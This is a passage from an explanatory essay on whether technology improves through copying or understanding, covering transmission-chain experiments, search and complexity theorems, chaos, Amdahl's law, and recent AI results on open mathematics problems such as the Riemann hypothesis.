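The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth students' averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed more than 70 percent of the gap.

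After building their wheels, the students judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Guessing would give about 3.3 right answers. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 and the fifth averaged 4.47, so measured understanding had not improved even though the wheels had improved a lot.

The experiment can't rule out a modest improvement in understanding. The 95 percent interval for the change ran from a loss of 0.34 points a generation to a gain of 0.25, and a gain of 0.25 would raise scores by one point over the four steps of a chain. The experiment also had no students who worked alone for 25 tries, so it doesn't show that a chain does better than one persistent person.

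### Passing on theories

In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of what makes the wheel faster and passed it on with their designs. These chains improved their wheels at about the same rate as the others.

Most of the theories were incomplete. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 got a theory about the moment of inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and only 6 got one that covered both. The other 18 got a theory that mentioned neither.

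Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on the test's questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The theories probably had this effect by limiting what students tried, since students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels also had a weaker understanding of the centre of mass.

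So a half-right explanation can narrow a search. The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim that explanations don't help. Understanding rose faster in the chains with theories, by an estimated 0.44 points a generation (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.81). Each student also received only one person's theory and could not choose a better one.

### Whether the test missed what people knew

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher who had no part in the study, objects that people can have some understanding of a technology even if it is imperfect. He points out that the students did not place the weights at random but avoided arrangements that reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and his colleagues agree that the students' hunches probably helped. They say they never claimed that reasoning plays no role, only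 that a technology can improve without its makers understanding it better.

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) give reasoning a larger role. In *The elephant in the room*, they argue that cumulative technological culture depends on *technical reasoning*, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. Their view still leaves plenty of room for copying. In a reply to critics (2020), they deny that the hypothesis plays down social learning or implies that people are technically omniscient.

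The Lyon team suspected that the test of understanding was flawed. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team's own account, "no difference" was never the right answer. A student who expected each kind of answer to be right equally often would have chosen "no difference" about three times in ten and been wrong each time. These errors would lower scores in every generation, so they can't explain a flat trend by themselves, but they could hide progress among students who understood the wheel well. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

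In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg. The wheels again improved. The speed of people's wheels was unrelated to their scores on the original kind of test, but was related to the quality of their written theories, which rose over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them.

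Better theories aren't clear evidence of better understanding either. Everyone after the first person in a Gothenburg chain could read the previous person's theory, so someone could write a good theory by copying it. In all three experiments, wheels improved along the chain, but whether understanding also improved seems to depend on how researchers measured it.

The wheel's simplicity makes the Lille result more impressive, because people who fail to understand a device with only two relevant properties would probably struggle more with a bow, whose parts interact in many ways. But the wheel is also unusually easy to improve by trial and error, which makes the result less impressive. Participants learned the exact speed of each design within a minute or so, and a bad design did no harm, whereas a family that shortened its cassava processing could wait years to see the damage.

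Högberg and colleagues add that participants never handled the wheel. Participants moved sliders on a computer, and some at first failed to notice the real wheel in front of them. They also could not invent a different kind of wheel, so the experiment covers how people refine a design but not how they come up with one.

### Taking away the chance to reason

Testing people's understanding can't show how much it contributed to their designs. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested this more directly by changing whether reasoning could help at all. They divided 450 people into 90 chains of five, with 30 for each version of the task.

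Some chains adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others saw four sliders with no mention of a wheel, but each setting earned the same money as in the wheel version. For the remaining chains, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the settings at random. Each setting still earned a fixed amount, but participants could not use a good result to predict which other settings would be good. These chains could improve only by finding a better setting by chance and keeping it.

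Rewards rose along the chains in all three versions. In the shuffled version, they rose by about 1.3 pence a generation (the maximum was 40 pence a try). Since that version had nothing to understand, its result is the clearest evidence that selective retention works without understanding.

Reasoning still made a large difference. People whose sliders had a learnable pattern earned about 11 pence more per try than those with shuffled rewards. Some of this gap was luck, because many people began with all four sliders equal, perhaps because it looked tidy, and equal settings happened to pay well when the rewards followed the wheel's physics.

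Saral and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with another 450 people. They made one weight heavier and rewarded the slowest wheel that still rolled, so equal settings no longer paid well. The advantage of a learnable pattern fell to about 3.9 pence, while copying with shuffled rewards added about 1 pence a generation. So in this task, being able to reason from earlier results was worth roughly as much as four generations of copying with shuffled rewards.

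Most of that advantage came in the first three generations. Later, the best settings lay close to ones where the wheel didn't move and earned nothing, and a rough idea of what worked was no longer enough. The researchers had predicted that a learnable pattern would make chains improve faster throughout, but the difference in rate was too small to detect in either experiment.

People who could watch the wheel did no better than people with unlabelled sliders. This counts against the idea that improvement depends on a special ability to reason about physical objects, at least for this task. People who knew it was a wheel made more sensible first tries, but they explored more widely, and people with sliders soon found the same good settings.

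The Lyon researchers could reply that technical reasoning matters more when people learn by watching. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues argue in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* that learners who reason about a technique tend to change it in similar directions. If so, a learner who misses a step might still work out what it was. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* reports that brain regions linked to technical reasoning are active when people watch someone make a tool. This suggests that observers think about how the tool works, but it does not suggest that doing so helps them copy better.

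### Keeping rare discoveries

Some techniques are hard to copy even when their inventor is willing to teach them. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) studied how such techniques survive, with 3,450 participants in 20 populations.

Each participant saw six images that had a hidden order. They could pick two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The aim was to sort all six with as few comparisons as possible.

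The people in the first generation worked alone. In each of the next 11 generations, 15 new people per population could learn from up to three members of the previous generation, whom they chose from a sample of eight. In ten populations they could see each possible teacher's score, and in the other ten they couldn't.

Participants rediscovered several methods from computer science. The most common was *selection sort*, which compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons and is easy to teach because the sequence never changes.

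*Gnome sort* is better but harder to learn. The user compares neighbouring images from left to right. When a pair swaps, the user keeps comparing the image that moved left with its new left-hand neighbour until a pair doesn't swap, then goes back to where they left off. This takes five comparisons if the images are already in order and about 11 on average if the order is random.

Only 20 of the 150 people who worked alone used gnome sort. When learners could see teachers' scores, gnome sort became the leading method in eight of the ten populations, and more than half of the participants in the last two generations used it. When scores were hidden, learners couldn't tell which teachers were best, and selection sort, the easiest method to pass on, took over in nine of the ten populations.

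On a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum, people who worked alone scored 0.33. In the last four generations, the average was 0.43 where scores were hidden and 0.51 where they were visible.

Thompson and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the wheel experiment by giving people working alone 52 tries, as many as four generations had in total. These people did better than populations that copied without seeing scores, but worse than populations that could choose successful teachers.

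Individual ability still mattered, because somebody had to discover gnome sort before others could copy it, and learners had to understand it. About 65 percent of the people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. When scores were visible, many more learners went to the best teachers, which made up for this.

People may also abandon a good method because it doesn't suit the way they think. *Hybrid social learning in human-Algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) concludes that a computer algorithm's solutions can improve performance in a chain, but that people's biases may keep them from preserving those solutions.

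### Larger groups and better-connected ones

Larger groups have an advantage when discoveries are rare. If each person working alone has a 13 percent chance of finding gnome sort, as in Thompson's first generation, the chance that at least one member of a group finds it is about one in three for a group of three and nearly 90 percent for a group of 15.

Derex, Beugin and colleagues tested the effect of group size in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). Groups of 2 to 16 players played a computer game with a simple task, making arrowheads, and a complex one, making fishing nets. Larger groups lost less of what they knew, improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both skills. This supports Henrich's explanation of why small populations lose techniques, though only in a short game.

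*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size. In fully connected groups, where everyone could learn from everyone else, people tended to copy whoever was doing best, and the variety of solutions fell sharply. Partly connected groups kept several approaches going, and some eventually reached complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

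Copying the current leader works well if every improvement leads towards the same best design, but badly if the leader's approach is a dead end or if the best solution combines ideas that people developed separately. Too little contact is also a problem, as in Henrich's model. In a simulation that Derex, Perreault and Boyd published in 2018, populations did best when they were partly divided.

### Why improvement usually stalls

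The wheel and the sorting task each have a best possible solution, so improvement has to stop eventually. Human technology has kept growing partly because people keep taking on new problems. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2026) simulate a society whose problems change along with its know-how.

They represent the know-how as a string of 0s and 1s and the society's problems, needs and goals as another string. The know-how is more effective the more closely the two strings match. If *d* is the smallest number of single-digit changes that would turn one string into the other, *k* is the length of the know-how and *p* is the length of the problems, then effectiveness is

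*E* = 1 − *d*/max(*k*, *p*)

and the society's resources are

*R* = *pE* − *k*(1 − *E*)

For example, suppose the know-how is 1011 and the problems are 10111. One added digit would make them match, so *E* is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and *R* is 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2. Adding the digit raises *E* to 1 and *R* to 5. After that, the society can gain more resources only by taking on more problems.

Resources determine how many changes the society can try at each step. Each change removes, flips or adds a random digit in one of the strings. The society keeps a change either regardless of its effect or only if it improves the match, depending on the strength of selection, which the researchers set separately for each string.

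About 98 percent of the simulated societies ran out of resources. When selection was very weak, the know-how and problem strings stopped matching and every society collapsed. When selection on both strings was very strong, societies hardly ever accepted a change once the strings matched, because no change could improve the match. Most of these societies stayed simple or collapsed, and their strings averaged only about 11 digits, though a few grew.

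Growth continues in the model only if the society accepts some changes that bring no immediate benefit, because these make new improvements possible. Selection must still be strong enough to keep the know-how effective and favour useful additions. Those additions must then bring in more resources, which allow more attempts.

The 98 percent figure covers every combination of settings the researchers tried, including hopeless ones, so it is not an estimate of how often real societies stall. Winters and Charbonneau also assume that a longer list of problems always offers more resources and that societies never trade or fight. Because the changes are random, the model doesn't show how much growth a society would gain from better ideas to choose from.

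### When copying beats reasoning

In these experiments, copying with selection does best when people can see quickly and accurately which solutions work. Hiding the scores in the sorting task made copying worse than practising alone, and hunters have no such scores when they decide whose bow to copy.

Selective retention also works better when failed attempts are quick and safe, because it needs many of them. A chain of participants testing wheels can make 25 attempts. If each attempt took a year or might kill someone, a person who could rule out bad designs in advance would have a much larger advantage.

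Reasoning helps most when similar solutions give similar results, because people can then learn about one solution by trying another. It was useless in the shuffled version of the slider task. In the version based on the wheel, it helped a great deal at first, then less as people approached the limit of what they could work out from a rough theory. Someone with a more precise theory might have kept improving, but none of the experiments tested that.

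Some objects are so simple that people hardly need to copy. In the basket-making experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who worked alone also improved their designs over repeated attempts, apparently by reasoning about what would hold more. Cumulative culture matters most for techniques that people can learn but that are too complex for one person to invent.

None of these experiments compared groups of more and less intelligent people, so they don't measure the returns to intelligence directly. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* describes a simulation that suggests what such a comparison might find. How individuals learned made little difference on easy tasks, but on hard ones the best populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who rarely invented anything from scratch and mostly recombined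 what others already knew.

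## What mathematics says about search, prediction and bottlenecks

A theorem applies to every problem-solver that meets its assumptions, even one far more intelligent than any human, while an experiment can test only the people who take part in it. Mathematics is therefore the most likely source of firm limits on intelligence, but those limits apply only to problems that fit the assumptions, and many real problems don't.

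### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that look for a good option by testing options one at a time. The method knows nothing about an option except the result of testing it, and never tests the same option twice. The options and the possible results are both finite in number, and a "problem" is any way of assigning results to options. Let N_a(*k*) be the number of problems on which method *a* gets a score of *k* after a given number of tests. Then for any two methods *a* and *b*, any score and any way of scoring,

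N_a(*k*) = N_b(*k*)

So averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well, and none does better than picking at random.

An example with three boxes is enough to show this. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher can open two boxes. Method A always opens boxes 1 and 2. Method B opens box 1, then box 2 if box 1 holds a coin or box 3 if box 1 is empty. In the table, 1 stands for a coin and 0 for an empty box.

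| Boxes 1, 2, 3 | Coins found by A | Coins found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Over all eight arrangements, the contents of box 1 provide no information about the other boxes. Responding to what is in box 1 therefore doesn't help Method B, although it makes the method look more intelligent.

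Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match. Only four arrangements remain, and across them B finds five coins in total and A finds four. If boxes 1 and 3 always match instead, B finds three and A still finds four. A pattern therefore helps only a method that fits it. Wolpert and Macready stress that the mere existence of structure is no reason to prefer one method to another, so whoever chooses the method has to know what the structure is.

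The theorem does not apply to real problems because they have patterns. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that all methods do equally well only if every way of shuffling the results among the options gives a problem just as likely as the original. In the wheel experiment, moving one weight by one position usually changed the speed only a little. Shuffling the speeds among the 20,736 wheels would almost certainly destroy that pattern, and no real set of rails and weights would produce the shuffled speeds. Saral and colleagues created an artificial problem of this kind by shuffling the rewards in their slider task.

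Igel and Toussaint add that when the theorem does not apply, it follows only that some method does better than another, perhaps by very little. David Wolpert gives a deeper reply in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Anyone who claims that their method works better on real problems is assuming that some problems are more likely than others, and a version of the theorem also holds on average over all such assumptions. This is correct, but it counts equally against all learning from experience, including learning that bread is nourishing. People who accept that the past is some guide to the future have already rejected the average on which the theorem depends.

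The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem. It doesn't rule out intelligence as defined here, which requires good solutions across many kinds of problem, but not all. The theorem also counts only tests, not time spent thinking, and doesn't cover methods that can examine how the problem works, such as calculating a wheel's moment of inertia before building it.

### Twenty choices

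Suppose a technique depends on 20 yes-or-no choices and works only if all 20 are right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. According to Igel and Toussaint, finding one of *n* solutions among *N* options takes an average of (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1) tests. With a single solution, that is about 524,000 tests. But if a searcher can confirm each choice separately, 20 tests are enough.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind trial and error would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. An equally clever burglar needs far fewer attempts because this feedback makes it possible to set one dial at a time. Selective retention works the same way, so it needs partial successes to keep.

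Partial successes also have to survive until someone can build on them. Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One starts over whenever the phone rings, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Simon estimates that the first man takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation from his assumptions gives about 2,000. Simon warns against taking the number seriously, but a society that writes down its half-finished ideas has an advantage similar to the second watchmaker's.

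Learning can give evolution feedback on partial solutions that would otherwise bring no benefit. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated organisms that had 20 possible brain connections and gained fitness only if all 20 were right. Each gene either fixed one connection or left the organism to set it by random trial during its life. Evolution never found the solution without learning, but with learning it succeeded after far fewer than a million organisms.

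An organism with ten correct genes and the other ten connections left open needs about 1,024 random tries to complete the set. It can therefore benefit from being half right, so selection can favour its genes. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. This reduces the number of organisms needed more than the number of tries, because each organism makes many tries in its lifetime. But a try takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism.

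#### What better guesses add

Intelligence can shorten a search even without partial feedback. Suppose a searcher has some idea of the right answer to each of the 20 choices, the guesses are independent, and each is right as often as the searcher expects. The sensible plan is to test the most likely combination first, then those that differ from it in one choice, then in two, and so on.

| Chance that each guess is right | Chance that the first combination works | Average tests needed |
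|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 524,000 |
| 60% | about 1 in 27,000 | 276,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 22,000 |
| 90% | 12% | 1,600 |

This arithmetic is relevant to the dispute over how blind cultural evolution was. A slight hunch about each choice roughly halves the search, and good judgement makes it hundreds of times shorter. But good judgement saves very few tests when a searcher can confirm each choice separately, because even blind guessing then takes only 20. Intelligence helps most when feedback is poor but there are clues to reason from.

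Simon argues that the clues that make a search selective always come from information about the world, through feedback on the current attempts or experience with earlier problems. If someone set the 20 choices by tossing a coin and left no trace of the result, no thinker could do better than the first row of the table. A patient person would still find the solution by working through a list, but not by thinking alone. So the sufficiency claim, taken literally, is false. However, the counterexample is artificial, since real problems nearly always come with some clues, and it doesn't show how far a superintelligence could get with the clues that people already have.

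### Hard problems with full information

A salesman with a perfect map can still be unable to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and 25 allow about 3 × 10²³. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need almost ten million years to check every trip through 25 cities.

Cleverer methods avoid checking every trip, but they probably have limits. Computer scientists call a method *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class in which an efficient method can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P differs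 from NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no efficient method can find the shortest round trip on every map.

Extra speed helps little against this kind of growth. If each added city doubles the running time, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies to critics who conclude from such results that even a superintelligence could do little more than people can. He mainly argues that the results concern exact answers in the worst case. Typical cases are often much easier, and an approximate answer is usually good enough. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Go, generalised to boards of any size, is also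 NP-hard, yet programs beat the best human players without playing perfectly.

People can often change the problem as well. A spy agency that can't break a cipher mathematically may steal the key, and a company that can't build a robot that sees well may paint lines on the warehouse floor for it to follow. These workarounds take intelligence, but they also take labor and materials.

The essay also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. Based on their ratings in 2016, a leading chess program would have scored about 94 percent against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If it had a 94 percent chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This doesn't hold for every problem. For example, a slightly shorter delivery route may be worth only slightly more.

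Branwen's reply is a strong argument against the claim that complexity makes greater intelligence useless, but it doesn't show that hardness rarely matters. For some NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Complexity no bar to AI* suggests that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when you look at approximate answers in average cases. Looking at those is a better test than looking at the worst case, but researchers have to do it one problem at a time.

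### Chaos

Forecasters face a different difficulty, because they never know the starting conditions exactly. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If the initial error is *e*₀ and errors double in every unit of time, the error after *t* units is *e*₀ × 2ᵗ. A forecast that can tolerate an error of *E* is therefore useful for

*T* = log₂(*E*/*e*₀)

units of time. Making the initial measurement 1,000 times more precise adds log₂(1,000), or about ten units. Making it a million times more precise adds about 20.

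The atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that when a system has both large and small structures, very small errors grow faster than large ones. Errors about small eddies quickly spread to whole weather systems, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. If halving the initial error added five days to a forecast, halving it again added two and a half, and so on, the total gain would never exceed ten days, however precise the measurements. This limit is the "butterfly effect" in its strict sense, and for detailed weather forecasts it is usually estimated at about two weeks.

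Better methods have still improved forecasts considerably within that limit. AI models trained on about 40 years of weather data now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, with far less computation. An earlier estimate was that this approach would need about 10³⁰ years of data.

These models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that both this failure and the models' accuracy arise because the training data leave out small, fast changes. The models seem to learn how those changes affect large weather systems without learning the rapid growth of errors. In a simplified simulation of the atmosphere, errors grew about eight times more slowly in a model trained only on coarse, large-scale data than in one trained on the full data.

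Tests of a real weather model, Pangu-Weather, fit this explanation. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that predicts one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its own accumulated errors may account for part of the difference.

Even the two-week limit is open to some doubt. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful predictions of past weather at least 33 days ahead, after the researchers adjusted the starting conditions to make the predictions more accurate. That adjustment depends on knowing what the weather turned out to be, so nobody could make it for next month's forecast. The adjusted conditions also helped much less in a second weather model, so some of the adjustment probably made up for errors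 in the first. But the result suggests that better starting conditions could extend forecasts beyond the usual limit.

Chaos limits detailed prediction, but it leaves room for coarser predictions and for control. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An unstable system can also be easier to steer than to predict, since a small push has a large effect. Most people can keep a broom upright on one palm, even if they couldn't predict which way it would fall if left alone. Branwen's essay quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. But control requires constant measurement and the power to act, so a superintelligence with no instruments would gain little from it.

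### Amdahl's law

Even perfect thinking takes up only part of most projects. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that someone can speed up, and *s* the factor by which they speed it up. Then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-month project consists of five months of thinking followed by five months of experiments. Thinking ten times faster would cut the project to five and a half months. Thinking infinitely fast would cut it to five, so faster thinking can at most double the project's speed. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed.

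The formula is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although Amdahl (1967) didn't write it down. He estimated that about 40 percent of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping that a computer had to do in sequence. He thought programmers might halve this housekeeping but probably couldn't cut it by two-thirds, so he concluded that using many processors at once could speed up computing by at most five to seven times. He was less pessimistic about bottlenecks in a single machine, because engineers had always found ways round them.

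Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with more computing power usually take on bigger problems. In three applications at Sandia National Laboratories, only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work had to run in sequence. By Amdahl's formula, 1,024 processors should have made these programs about 110 to 200 times faster, but Gustafson reports speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. He got these figures by letting the problems grow with the machine, which increased the work the processors could share but left the sequential part about the same. The formula is still correct for a problem of fixed size. A faster thinker might likewise get far more out of each experiment, but the result of the original experiment would not arrive any sooner.

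A more important reply is that better thinking can shorten the slow steps themselves. Saylor Academy's teaching material gives the time a program takes when someone also speeds up the slow part, by a factor *O*. In terms of the original time, the result is

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*)/*O* + *p*/*s*)

If better planning makes four-fifths of the experiments in the ten-month project unnecessary, *O* is 5 and the experiments take one month. Infinitely fast thinking then makes the project ten times faster instead of twice as fast. A scientist might also replace an experiment with a simulation, which moves work from the slow part to the fast part and raises *p*. Using today's *p* to predict what a superintelligence could do assumes that it would run the same experiments as people now. Only measurements, such as those of AI's effect on research, can show how far the slow steps shrink.

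Some slow steps are harder to remove than others. To find out whether a drug prevents strokes over ten years, researchers could wait ten years. A cleverer team might look for a change in the blood that appears within months and predicts strokes. But someone would first have to establish that the change predicts strokes, which could also take years unless old medical records already contain the evidence.

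## What more capable AI systems have and have not solved

Mathematics has fewer bottlenecks than most research because mathematicians do not have to wait for patients to fall ill or for materials to arrive. People can also check a proof without running an experiment. If greater intelligence brings high returns anywhere, it should do so in mathematics.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Errors in the original set may have caused some right answers to be marked wrong in 2025, but hardly enough to explain a rise this large.

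The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so a high score shows that a model can do what some expert has done. Open problems are a harder test.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built from 68 of these problems, which Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

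GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and its total rose to 5.

| Problem | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
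| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| Most of the other 63 | 172 | 0 | |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Each successful attempt cost at most $1,384, so nearly all the money went to failed attempts.

Astra's 14 successes fell on only five problems, two of which it solved every time. Luck doesn't explain this concentration, because if every attempt at every problem had had the same chance of success, the successes would probably have fallen on about a dozen problems. Trying again helped on problems 1, 548 and 571, but most problems seem to have been beyond Astra at these budgets, though with only two to five attempts at each, a small chance of success could easily have gone unnoticed.

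The test may also understate what the model can do, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. Earlier in the year, another OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result not yet in Lean's library. A model could find a good approach to one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

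Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 previously unsolved problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI had solved many of them with a newer model that it had not released. One model's failures in September were a poor guide to what AI could do in October, although 51 problems were still open.

### Hundreds of results at once

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. On 6 October, the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing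 at $100 to $1,000 per result.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372, or about 234. That is 6 percent of the problems the model tried. If the failed attempts took as much computing as the successful ones, the figure for each full solution should be about 17 times the one quoted. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems the company counts.

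It is still uncertain how many of the proofs are right. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had then confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count of 127 problems with Lean code, or 34 percent. OpenAI has been adding Lean proofs as it obtains them, which may explain the difference.

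The company has not published which problems defeated the model, so outsiders can't tell what kind of problem is still too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats a broader complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes but not failures and often don't disclose the cost. Tao also objects that outsiders don't know how much mathematicians helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

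OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. His objection concerns how few resources and how little help the model needed. The proofs that have passed Lean's checks are valid regardless of who or what found them.

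### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

One of OpenAI's October papers had already claimed a weaker result, which implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, the limit falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

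Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and dozens of people had compiled it within a day. Volunteers confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence in the result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

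The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the best evidence so far that returns to intelligence can be very high. Generations of gifted mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, and the proof needed no new instrument or experiment. However, Claude built on other people's work. The proof uses published theorems, and both the theorems and Mathlib are products of cumulative culture. Claude also had an expert collaborator, Levent Alpöge. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his contribution mattered more at the start.

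People do not yet understand the proof well. Alpöge says he is presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and that his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has begun a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Mathematicians can already use the theorem, much as Tukanoan cooks use a cassava-processing method they can't fully explain, though in the theorem's case computers have checked every step of the proof.

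Some mathematicians think the lack of understanding is a serious loss. In September, after OpenAI claimed to have solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter. They warned that AI companies could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. A proof that nobody can follow may do little to help people solve other problems.

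### Search by variation and selection

Some AI systems improve their solutions through selective retention. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies it to computer programs:

1. A person supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it.
2. A language model looks at some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
3. A computer runs each changed program and scores it.
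4. The system keeps the high scorers, along with some variety, and uses them to prompt the next round of changes.

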